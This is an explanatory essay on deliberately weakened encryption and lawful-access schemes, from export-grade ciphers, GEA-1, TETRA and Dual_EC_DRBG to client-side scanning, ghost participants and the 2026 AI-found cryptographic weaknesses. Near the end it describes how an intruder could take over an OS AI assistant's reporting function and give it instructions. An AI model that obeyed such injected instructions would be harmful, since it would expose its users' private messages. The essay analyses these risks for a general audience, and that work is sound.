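Public-key encryption needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers do. RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Known methods for finding them are far faster than trying every possibility, so a 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than a 128-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

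### Export-grade encryption on the web

In 1995 the browser company Netscape developed SSL, the protocol that first secured web connections. American law restricted the export of strong encryption at the time, so SSL and its successor, TLS, included "export-grade" options, with RSA keys of no more than 512 bits or ciphers with 40-bit keys. A browser and a website agreed on an option at the start of each connection. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many programs kept the weak options so that they could still connect to old software.

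Few people worried about this, for three reasons that Matthew Green gives in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). A modern browser and server were supposed to choose strong encryption even if the server also supported weak encryption. Experts believed that almost no servers still supported weak encryption. Breaking a 512-bit key was possible but seemed too much work to repeat for every connection.

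All three assumptions failed in March 2015, when researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA disclosed an attack called FREAK. They tested how web software reacted to out-of-order messages and found that many browsers would accept an export-grade key they had not asked for. An attacker who controlled a point on the network between a browser and a website could request the weak key from the site and pass it to the browser. About 10% of popular sites were vulnerable, according to Nadia Heninger's slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

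The attacker still had to break the key, but often only once, because many servers kept the same weak key until restarted, which happens rarely. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the key for the NSA's own website. They could then insert content into the pages a visitor saw, but they got no access to the agency's network. Virus Bulletin thought the attack was of little use to ordinary criminals, who seldom control the right point on a network, but more useful to intelligence services.

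Two months later, a second team disclosed Logjam, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Logjam attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two devices agree on a secret key over an open line. The exchange uses a large prime number, which the export rules had limited to 512 bits. Unlike FREAK, which relied on mistakes in particular programs, Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the option it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off an export-grade exchange as a normal one.

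Among the million most popular domains, 539,000 had encrypted sites, and 8.4% of those sites were vulnerable to Logjam. Most of the computation needed to break an exchange depends only on the prime, and 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. The researchers spent a week on each prime, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for the early stages. After that, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Two weeks of preparation was therefore enough to attack connections to more than 41,000 popular sites. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation to about two days per prime.

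Export law required short keys in exported products, but it did not require anyone to keep supporting them after 2000. The arrangement was public, since the options appeared in public standards under names that included the word "EXPORT". The purpose of the short keys is partly inferred. Adrian and colleagues write that the key sizes were meant to be "tractable only to NSA". They cite no document for this, but it is hard to see what other purpose a limit on strength could have had.

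Software makers share the blame, because they had fifteen years to remove the options. Their excuse was that removing an old option can cut off customers, while leaving it in seemed harmless. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes.

### A mobile-data cipher with 24 missing bits

GPRS, an early mobile-data service, gave many people their first internet connection on a phone in the early 2000s. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had a group of experts design the GPRS cipher GEA-1 in 1998 and kept the design secret. GEA-1 used a 64-bit key to protect traffic between the phone and the nearest base station.

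In 2011, the researchers Nohl and Melette reported that they had reverse-engineered GEA-1 from real equipment, and they broke it on stage in under 15 minutes. They did not publish the details of their attack. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and gave the first public explanation of the weakness in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021).

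GEA-1 keeps its working data in three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits, which it fills from a 64-bit value derived from the key. Because of the way the cipher fills them, the first and third registers can start in only 2^40 combinations, although their combined 64 bits should allow close to 2^64. An attacker can search those combinations and deal with the remaining register separately, so the attack takes about as much work as finding a 40-bit key. Beierle and colleagues recovered keys in an average of 25 minutes on a computer cluster, after half an hour of one-time preparation.

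They then checked whether the 24-bit loss could have been an accident. They generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as GEA-1's, and the worst pair lost 9 bits. This is strong evidence that somebody chose the registers to produce the weakness. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, a 2022 follow-up by Amzaleg and Dinur, describes the weakness as "presumably hidden intentionally".

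The reason was probably export control. ETSI's public report listed exportability as a design requirement and concluded that the finished cipher would be exportable and give "an adequate level of security". ETSI did not disclose there that this meant 40 bits. The designers concealed how they had met the export rules, which were public.

Nobody has established which country's rule set the 40-bit figure. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that relaxed controls on ciphers an attacker could break in 2^40 attempts. The matching number suggests a link, but the exemption covered using and importing such ciphers, not exporting them, and another clause already exempted ordinary mobile phones. The decree shows that regulators regarded 40 bits as a meaningful threshold, but not that it dictated the design of GEA-1.

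ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including an iPhone 8 and a Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported it. A survey of 100 mobile operators had found none that used the cipher, so the direct danger was small. But an attacker with a fake base station could in some circumstances use a phone's support for GEA-1 to recover the key to an earlier session that a stronger cipher had protected. The industry began testing new phones for GEA-1 only in 2021, after the researchers reported the problem.

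GEA-2 succeeded GEA-1 about a year later, when export controls had eased. The researchers found no deliberate weakness in it, but they could still break it with about 2^45 operations if they already knew a long stretch of the traffic. ETSI later decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

### The police radio cipher with a 32-bit key

ETSI also developed TETRA, a radio standard for police forces, emergency services and armed forces. Pipelines, railways and power grids use it to carry data and commands. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that more than 100 countries have TETRA systems. The standard's four original ciphers, designed in the 1990s, have 80-bit keys, the same length as Skipjack's. One of them, TEA2, was for European public-safety services, and ETSI approved another, TEA1,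 for general use worldwide. Manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements before they could see any of the ciphers.

Meijer and his two colleagues at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted three of the ciphers from Motorola radio software. They found that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An eavesdropper who knew this could decrypt live or recorded traffic without transmitting, and could encrypt forged messages. The researchers told the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and published in 2023, after giving manufacturers time to prepare.

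ETSI denied that TEA1's shorter key was a backdoor. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, said that TEA1 could not have been exported with a full-strength key and that ETSI would have preferred a stronger one. The designers had received "some assistance from some government authorities". ETSI's TETRA project did not know about the shorter key until the designers delivered the cipher.

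Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, though he admitted he was assuming this. His own rule of thumb, that computing power doubles every 18 months, suggests otherwise. At that rate, computing power grows about 100,000-fold in 25 years, so a search that took 52 seconds in 2023 would have taken one comparable machine about two months. A hundred machines could have done it in less than a day, so 32 bits might have stopped a hobbyist but not a foreign intelligence service.

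Export control explains why TEA1 was weak, but it does not fully explain the choice of 32 bits. The web's export-grade ciphers and the French decree both set a limit of 40 bits, and a 32-bit key is 256 times easier to find than a 40-bit one. Murgatroyd did not identify a rule that required 32. In *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, the security writer Bruce Schneier infers that intelligence agencies weakened the cipher to make eavesdropping easy, and he quotes ETSI's statement that its standards "have been specified together with national security agencies". The two explanations are compatible, since governments restricted exports largely so that they could keep reading foreign communications.

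It is easier to establish that the weakening was covert, since customers believed they were buying 80-bit protection. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers, but the confidentiality agreements left customers unable to check. Governments knew about the weakness anyway. In a leaked 2006 cable about a proposed sale of Italian radios to Iran, American diplomats described the encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had also found the flaw, using ciphers from an anonymous source, but did not plan to publish it.

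Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, but he agreed that an intelligence agency would not announce one. Someone who only listens also leaves no trace.

A corrected version of TEA1 would not work with existing radios, so an operator who wants to change ciphers has to update or replace every radio in the network. Meijer and colleagues saw no secure way to do this gradually. ETSI has since designed new ciphers, which it also kept secret at first, on what Murgatroyd called a strong recommendation from governments. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* records that ETSI decided to publish its ciphers only after Midnight Blue had reverse-engineered them.

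Murgatroyd had advised anyone who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption on top of TETRA's own. Midnight Blue next examined one such product, for Sepura radios. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that it was based on AES, a respected public cipher, with a 128-bit key. But Bokslag (2025) announced that one version cut the key to 56 bits, and called the weakening intentional. At least one version of the recommended remedy therefore had the same kind of defect as TEA1. Press coverage quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* says it is unclear who uses the weakened version or whether they know about the weakness.

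The follow-up is also relevant to a dispute over the harm an attacker could do. In 2023 Murgatroyd said that sending false commands to a pipeline or railway would be much harder than listening in. Two years later, Bokslag's talk was to include a demonstration of data injection on an industrial control network, an attack he said had previously been theoretical.

### A random-number generator with a possible trapdoor

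An attacker who can predict a key does not need to search for it. Devices make keys from random numbers, and most produce those numbers with a generator, a procedure that turns a small secret starting value into a long stream of numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The standard gave two fixed points, P and Q, without saying how the NSA had chosen them. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result. It also multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.

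Now suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a number d and set P = d × Q. That person can take the output, s × Q, and multiply it by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P.

The result gives the generator's next secret number, and therefore every later output. The generator holds back 16 bits of each result, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities to test. Many protocols send some random numbers openly at the start of a connection, then use the same generator to make the secret key. An eavesdropper who knows d can work out the key from the open numbers. Anyone else would have to calculate d from P and Q, which is as hard as the problem that protects ordinary elliptic-curve encryption.

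Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, a year after NIST had published the standard. They did not claim that the NSA had kept such a number, and it's impossible to tell from P and Q whether it had. The issue became urgent in September 2013, when newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described efforts to weaken encryption standards. The *New York Times* linked those efforts to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator and withdrew it the following year.

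No law required companies to use Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST's standard offered three alternatives. The NSA apparently influenced both the standard and the market covertly. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Experts now widely accept that the NSA holds d, but this is still an inference. Preneel lists the generator among the agency's responses to the spread of encryption after 1994, and CERT.at describes it as an attempt to plant a backdoor.

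### The replaced constant at Juniper

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments relied on these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt private traffic sent across the internet. After the Snowden reports, Juniper said that its customers were safe because it had chosen its own Q instead of the NSA's and because its software passed the output through a second generator before using it.

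In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Stephen Checkoway and colleagues compared old versions of the software and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with a different point in 2012. Whoever did this could have chosen the new point to match a secret number of their own, which would have let them decrypt recorded VPN traffic. Juniper shipped the altered software to customers as an official release.

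The second generator should have prevented this, but a programming error kept it from ever running. Juniper had introduced the error in 2008, in the same series of changes that added Dual_EC_DRBG. Those changes also lengthened the random numbers that the firewalls sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to use a trapdoor. Checkoway and colleagues could not show that anyone at Juniper had planned this combination, though it looks suspicious. They also could not tell whether Juniper's original Q had a trapdoor, because the company had not shown how it generated Q.

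Juniper confirmed that the 2012 change was unauthorised but did not say who was responsible. It is fairly safe to infer that the intruder knew the matching secret number, since replacing the point would otherwise have achieved nothing.

### Weaknesses meant for one party

Intelligence officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness they believe only their own side can exploit. The barrier that keeps others out may be the computing power required, a secret design, or a secret number. Each barrier failed in at least one of these cases.

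| Weakness | Entered use | Public discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade web encryption | From 1995 | 2015, when FREAK showed that attackers could force it on modern browsers | About 20 years |
| GEA-1 | Designed in 1998, in wide use soon after | 2011 for a working attack, 2021 for an explanation | About 10 and 20 years |
| TEA1 | 1990s | 2023 | About 25 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2007 for the possible trapdoor, 2013 for evidence of NSA involvement | 1 and 7 years |
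| Juniper's replaced constant | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Outsiders found the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG quickly because NIST had published the design, while the secret ciphers went without outside scrutiny for much longer. But publication did not keep weak designs out of use. The web's export-grade options had been public all along, and Juniper adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2008, a year after the warning about its possible trapdoor.

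The cost of computing is a poor barrier to attack because it falls while the weak system stays in use. Adrian and colleagues also studied 1024-bit primes that millions of servers shared, though export law had not weakened them. In 2015 they estimated that special hardware to prepare an attack on one such prime within a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They later reduced this to about $13 million, though that figure relies on some optimistic assumptions. An attack on the most common prime would have exposed about two-thirds of the VPN servers they sampled. They suspect the NSA had already carried out such an attack because it would fit leaked descriptions of the agency's VPN decryption, but they acknowledge other possible explanations. CERT.at notes that investment in AI has made a lot of suitable computing power available to rent.

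Weak encryption can outlast the rule that created it, which makes the fall in cost matter more. American companies could export much stronger products after 2000, yet the FREAK and Logjam attacks still worked in 2015. Phone makers were still including GEA-1 five years after ETSI had banned it. A government can repeal an order to weaken encryption, but it cannot recall the software and equipment already in use, and manufacturers have little reason to remove something that still works.

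The secret number in Dual_EC_DRBG, d, was a much better barrier. Nobody is known to have calculated the NSA's d, if it exists, and faster computers would not have helped much. Juniper's intruder avoided having to calculate it by changing the point, which gave the intruder an equally exclusive trapdoor in a system that somebody else had built.

Key escrow could fail in the same way if devices encrypt copies of their session keys for an escrow agent. An intruder who could replace the agent's public key in an official software update would receive the copies instead, without needing the agent's well-guarded private key. The police might not notice until they had a warrant and found that their own key no longer worked. Regular test decryptions would expose a simple replacement sooner, but someone would also have to inspect the software to catch an intruder who added a second key and left the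 first in place.

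## Access through the device, the app or the cloud account

Strong encryption protects a message only while it travels between two devices. Both devices have to hold the readable text at some point, and many people also keep a copy in a cloud backup. Officials and companies have therefore looked for ways to get the data from the devices or backups while leaving the encryption intact.

### The ghost participant

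The best-known proposal for live messages came from Levy and Robinson, senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they suggested that a provider could silently add the police to a chat or call, much as early digital telephone exchanges had used conference calling for wiretaps. They called key escrow under a government-controlled global key "catastrophically dumb". They also thought it "daft" to rely entirely on lawful hacking, which would require agencies to stockpile vulnerabilities.

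The idea works because messaging companies control the directory of public keys. Suppose Alice writes to Bob. Her app asks the company for Bob's public key and encrypts the message with it. The company can't read the message, but Alice relies on it to send her Bob's key and nobody else's. The *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019) sets out two changes that a "ghost" would require:

1. The company would add a police key to the conversation, so that Alice's app encrypted each message for the police as well as for Bob.
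2. The app would have to keep quiet about it. Apps normally show a notice when someone joins a group, and some can warn users when a contact's key changes. Signal and WhatsApp also let two people compare a "safety number", a string of digits calculated from both their keys. The company would have to suppress the notices, change the encryption scheme, or do both.

Levy and Robinson wrote that "you don't even have to touch the encryption". Their proposal does leave the cipher unchanged, but a chat with a hidden third device, or ghost, is no longer end-to-end encrypted in the usual sense. The proposal avoids the worst feature of key escrow, since the ghost receives only messages sent after it joins and forward secrecy still protects the earlier ones. Levy and Robinson also wanted an employee of the provider to take part in every request, which would limit how widely the method could be used.

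The letter had 47 signatories: 23 civil society groups, 7 companies and trade associations, and 17 experts (Franklin and Thompson, 2019, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*). Levy and Robinson expected to suppress notices only for the target and possibly the people the target talks to. The signatories' most important technical objection was that the company would have to rewrite the app everybody uses, so any mistake in the new function could expose every user.

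A company could in principle send an altered app to one suspect. An Obama administration working group considered something similar for locked devices and warned that people who learned of it might turn off software updates, which would leave known flaws in their phones unfixed.

The ability to hide participants would also help an intruder. Someone who broke into a company's key directory today could add their own key, but an attentive user might notice the warning. If the app could hide participants and the intruder learned to trigger that function, they could read any new messages they chose without alerting anyone. The Athens intruders did much the same with phone calls.

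The signatories also doubted that internal rules would prevent abuse by officials. A former American police officer discovered that 104 officers in 18 agencies had looked up her driving-licence record 425 times. Looking up a record is much easier than getting a company to add a ghost, so this case is only weak evidence that officials would abuse the ghost, but it is a reason not to rely on police procedures alone.

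### Apple's plan to check photos

Client-side scanning doesn't need an extra participant, because software on the user's own device checks the content. In August 2021 Apple announced the first detailed plan to do this on a large scale. It wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users were uploading to its iCloud Photos service. Anyone who turned that service off would avoid the scan. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review, Apple (2021), describe the steps:

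1. Child-safety organisations would turn known abuse images into fingerprints, which are short strings of digits calculated from a picture. Apple would keep only fingerprints submitted by at least two organisations under different governments, and put an encrypted list of them in every phone's operating system.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate its fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash. Cropping a picture slightly or turning it black and white should not change the result.
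3. The phone would compare the fingerprint with the list, using a cryptographic method that hid the answer from the phone itself. It would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a version of the picture, such as a low-resolution copy.
4. Apple could open vouchers only for an account with more matches than a set threshold, initially about 30. The method splits a secret into pieces. If the threshold is ten, any ten pieces rebuild the secret and nine reveal nothing. Phones would also send dummy vouchers, so that Apple could not count the matches below the threshold.
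5. Above the threshold, Apple could open only the matching vouchers. A second fingerprinting program on its servers would check the pictures, and then an employee would look at them. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the American clearinghouse for such cases, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. It described the margin as two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate. For someone with 100,000 photos, the expected number of false matches would be

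100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1,

far short of 30. If the errors were independent, a user would need about 5.7 million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

The threshold was therefore more than adequate against false matches that occur by chance. The assumption that these matches are independent is doubtful, because people take many nearly identical pictures and one false match could lead to several more, but Apple had left a wide margin for this. The calculation does not cover false matches that someone creates on purpose.

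### Collisions within two weeks

An early version of NeuralHash was already in iPhones. On 18 August 2021, about two weeks after Apple's announcement, a programmer published a reconstruction of it. Within hours, someone else claimed to have made a collision, which is a pair of different images with the same fingerprint, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the publication, anonymous programmers had made several images to match a chosen target and released a tool for making more.

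Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) followed with a systematic test in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They used fingerprints of 20,580 dog pictures in place of the real list and tried to alter 10,000 other photos so that each matched one of those fingerprints. They succeeded with about 90%. Some of the altered photos had conspicuous patches of colour, but many looked almost unchanged. The researchers also found that small alterations could change a picture's fingerprint, which might let an abuse image escape detection.

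Apple told reporters that the programmer had reconstructed a version different from the one it planned to use. It had a better answer in its security review, where it had anticipated forged matches. To frame someone, an attacker would have to get more than 30 altered images into that person's iCloud library, and the images would have to fool the second fingerprinting program and then an employee looking at them. Struppek and colleagues tested only NeuralHash, so their success rate doesn't show how often anyone could have beaten the whole system. An attacker could also frame someone more easily by using real abuse images. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists.

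The collisions showed how quickly outsiders can study a program once it is on their own devices. A scanner on a company's server is harder to examine, and the company can watch for suspicious attempts to do so.

Abelson and colleagues raised the more serious objection that Apple's safeguards depended on Apple's own decisions. Apple could lower the threshold, or a government could press it to. Two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same fingerprints of political images. Apple promised to refuse such requests and pointed out that a government would also have to coerce Apple's reviewers. The critics replied that Apple had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Those concessions make Apple's promise less reassuring, though they don't prove that it would have reported dissidents.

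Apple postponed its photo-scanning plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it, without explaining why, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, later gave the reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would "create new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit". He also feared that a tool built to find abuse images would lead to demands to search messages for other things. Apple (2023) released no technical analysis with the letter.

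This reversal is significant because Apple had invested heavily in the design and had defended it against the same objections two years earlier. It is weaker as technical evidence, because the letter doesn't identify a flaw that would give a thief access and is partly about scanning photos in the cloud, which the 2021 design was meant to avoid.

### Scanners as a way into the phone

*Bugs in our Pockets* is about scanning in general, and many of its authors had also written the papers against key escrow. It argues that the danger depends heavily on where the scanner runs.

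| Where the scanner runs | How a user might avoid it | What an intruder could reach |
|---|---|---|
| In one app | Switch to another app | The content that app handles |
| In a layer between apps and the operating system, as Apple planned | Avoid whatever triggers it, such as uploading a photo | More than one app's content in some designs, but not the whole phone |
| In the operating system | Probably only by changing devices | Every app's data, passwords, location, microphone and camera |

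The clearest warning comes from China, where the government in 2009 required a filter called Green Dam on all new personal computers. The government advertised it as protection from pornography, but the filter also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported users to the authorities. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take over the computer. Abelson and colleagues concede that such an attack would have been much less likely against Apple's design. Green Dam is good evidence that a mandated scanner can make computers less safe, but we can learn little from it about how risky a carefully written one would be.

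Even a scanner without bugs would give attackers new targets. Anyone who could alter the list, at the organisation that compiles it or on the server that distributes it, could search millions of phones for something else. Users could not easily notice the change, because the images behind the list are illegal to possess and have to stay secret. Abelson and colleagues also doubt that scanning would catch determined offenders, citing an experiment in which barely visible changes hid 99.9% of the images from detection.

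Levy and Robinson, who wrote the ghost proposal, took the other side in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), stressing that they were not stating government policy. They wanted the debate to start from the crimes and gave figures for the scale of the problem. In 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearinghouse. It passed 20,038 of them to local police, and in the same year more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntarily for child-abuse offences. Levy and Robinson could not say how many of these cases began with an automated match.

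They accepted that collisions were easy to make, but expected several independent checks to stop a false report before it reached the police. To prevent governments from adding other images, they proposed that child-protection groups agree on one list and use cryptography to let auditors confirm its contents. They conceded that offenders who share images with each other might disable a scanner, but a child being groomed by an adult is very unlikely to do so.

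Their most promising idea is a language model on the child's device that would look for signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation. The provider would see the messages only if the child agreed. This avoids secret reporting, the feature that makes most scanning so useful to an intruder. It does not help with adults who willingly exchange abuse images.

Levy and Robinson concluded that scanning could be safe "in many of the situations one will encounter". Their answer on the list is less convincing, because an auditor can confirm that the current list contains only abuse images but can't stop a government from ordering a second one later. They acknowledge that the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones. On bugs, they say only that engineers would have to build the system properly, like the rest of the service. That is true, but each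 added component can introduce more bugs.

### The European regulation

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse, widely known as Chat Control, included scanning encrypted content. Negotiators have provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the proposal, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). An interim regulation adopted in July 2026 allows providers to scan other content voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported that Parliament had pushed that month to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the interim rules.

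The permanent law is unfinished. Member states and Parliament disagree over whether services may choose to scan all users or must scan only suspects, according to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of political talks on 29 September brought no agreement on private chats. The negotiators must also decide whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, and whether a judge must approve it. National ambassadors were due to discuss their position on 2 December, and the next round of talks is scheduled for 8 December.

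If the exclusion remains, the regulation will not require a scanner inside end-to-end encrypted apps. Scanning on a provider's servers also reduces privacy, but it uses access the provider already has.

### Britain's order to Apple

Cloud backups are often the simplest way for police to get messages, because the provider usually holds a key. Apple's standard iCloud backup can include the key to a user's stored iMessages, so Apple may be able to hand over conversations that it could not read in transit. In December 2022, Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups end to end.

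In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to this data, for users anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids companies from revealing that they have received one. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

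In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' data. The Home Office's policy is not to confirm or deny such orders, so outsiders have had to follow the dispute through leaks, tribunal rulings and changes to Apple's products.

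When Apple withdrew the feature, the British authorities got much of what they wanted without a new access mechanism. Apple holds the keys to new users' backups, as it already did for most people. These users have lost some protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's systems or sends Apple a convincing forged request, but the withdrawal added no new function for an intruder to exploit.

The worldwide order would have been more dangerous. Apple would have needed a way into the backups of people who had chosen a setting that shut Apple out. Limiting the order to Britain reduces the number of people at risk, but if Apple had to build a way in for British users, other governments could demand the same one.

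### AI assistants in the operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft are building AI assistants into their operating systems. An assistant that summarises a chat or arranges a dinner from it has to read the messages after the app has decrypted them. Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal argued in 2026 that this creates a new place where someone can take the messages, however strong the encryption between the phones. Microsoft's Recall, for example, regularly saves searchable screenshots if the user turns it on, including of any messages on display. In May 2025 Signal began blocking such screenshots of its Windows app by default.

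Governments do not mandate these assistants. Companies build them as commercial products, and can redesign or withdraw them.

An operating system has always been able to read the screen, but an assistant may add a lasting, searchable record of what was on it. Forward secrecy and disappearing messages do little to protect text that another program has saved. Some assistants can also send emails or use websites, so they could be used to send stolen messages off the phone. The risk is smaller if the assistant works entirely on the device, keeps no record and cannot send anything without the user's approval.

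The authorities could order access to such an assistant in several ways. If it sends text to the maker's servers, they could ask for whatever the maker keeps there. If it keeps a record on the phone, they could ask the maker for a way to copy it. The most far-reaching order would require the assistant to watch for certain content and report it. Whether any current law would allow this depends on the country, but much of the technical work would already be done, because the assistant can read and interpret the content.

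An AI assistant made to report on its users would be a form of client-side scanning with fewer built-in limits. Apple's 2021 system could recognise only close copies of listed images. An assistant could follow a plain-language instruction, such as "report anyone who seems to be planning a protest", and auditors would have no list of images to check it against. It would also make mistakes. Abelson and colleagues calculated that if scanners wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, large messaging services would have to review millions of messages a day.

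An intruder who took over the reporting function could also give it instructions, and would not have to break into each messaging app separately. Today, a company that discovers such a weakness can withdraw the feature while it looks for a fix, and worried users can switch it off. An order requiring the assistant to keep reporting could remove both options.

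## What AI agents have been shown to find and break into

Finding the flaws in Clipper and TETRA took skilled people, as did rewriting the software in Vodafone's switches. AI agents can now do some of this work. In the first week of December 2026, the NSA, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. The details remain secret, so outsiders must judge the agents mostly by earlier results with published costs and by known break-ins.

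### The December 2026 disclosures

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces today's public-key methods with ones designed to withstand quantum computers. This time the agency also cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had disclosed (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that night.

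The NSA didn't name the affected systems. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Those two families of public-key methods have protected web connections for decades.

The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also tried to calm people, writing in a separate statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Bitcoin still fell sharply. By Saturday, an American official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that nobody needed to hoard food (2026, *The world is not ending*).

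That day Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, though they had previously expected the move to take several years. This faster schedule may be the most informative part of the statement, because the companies know what they found and are spending money to protect their systems from it.

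These findings do not mean that anyone can read encrypted traffic today. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. "Enough" could mean almost any amount. NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 112-bit key for a symmetric cipher. If, to use invented numbers, a new method cut the work of breaking that RSA key from 2^112 steps to 2^100, it would be a major advance, 4,096 times faster, but nobody could carry out 2^100 steps. A cut to 2^70 steps would make it feasible for a wealthy government to break the key.

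Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, made the same distinction two days before the NSA's announcement. He wrote that a publishable result, even a major one, is very different from one that breaks real traffic, and that designers leave a margin for breakthroughs. The NSA, which had inside knowledge that Schneier lacked, still called for urgency, so the finding is probably more than a curiosity.

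The agency is partly worried about traffic that people are sending now, because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Forward secrecy doesn't protect against this, since someone who can solve the mathematical problem behind the key exchange can work out each temporary key from the recording.

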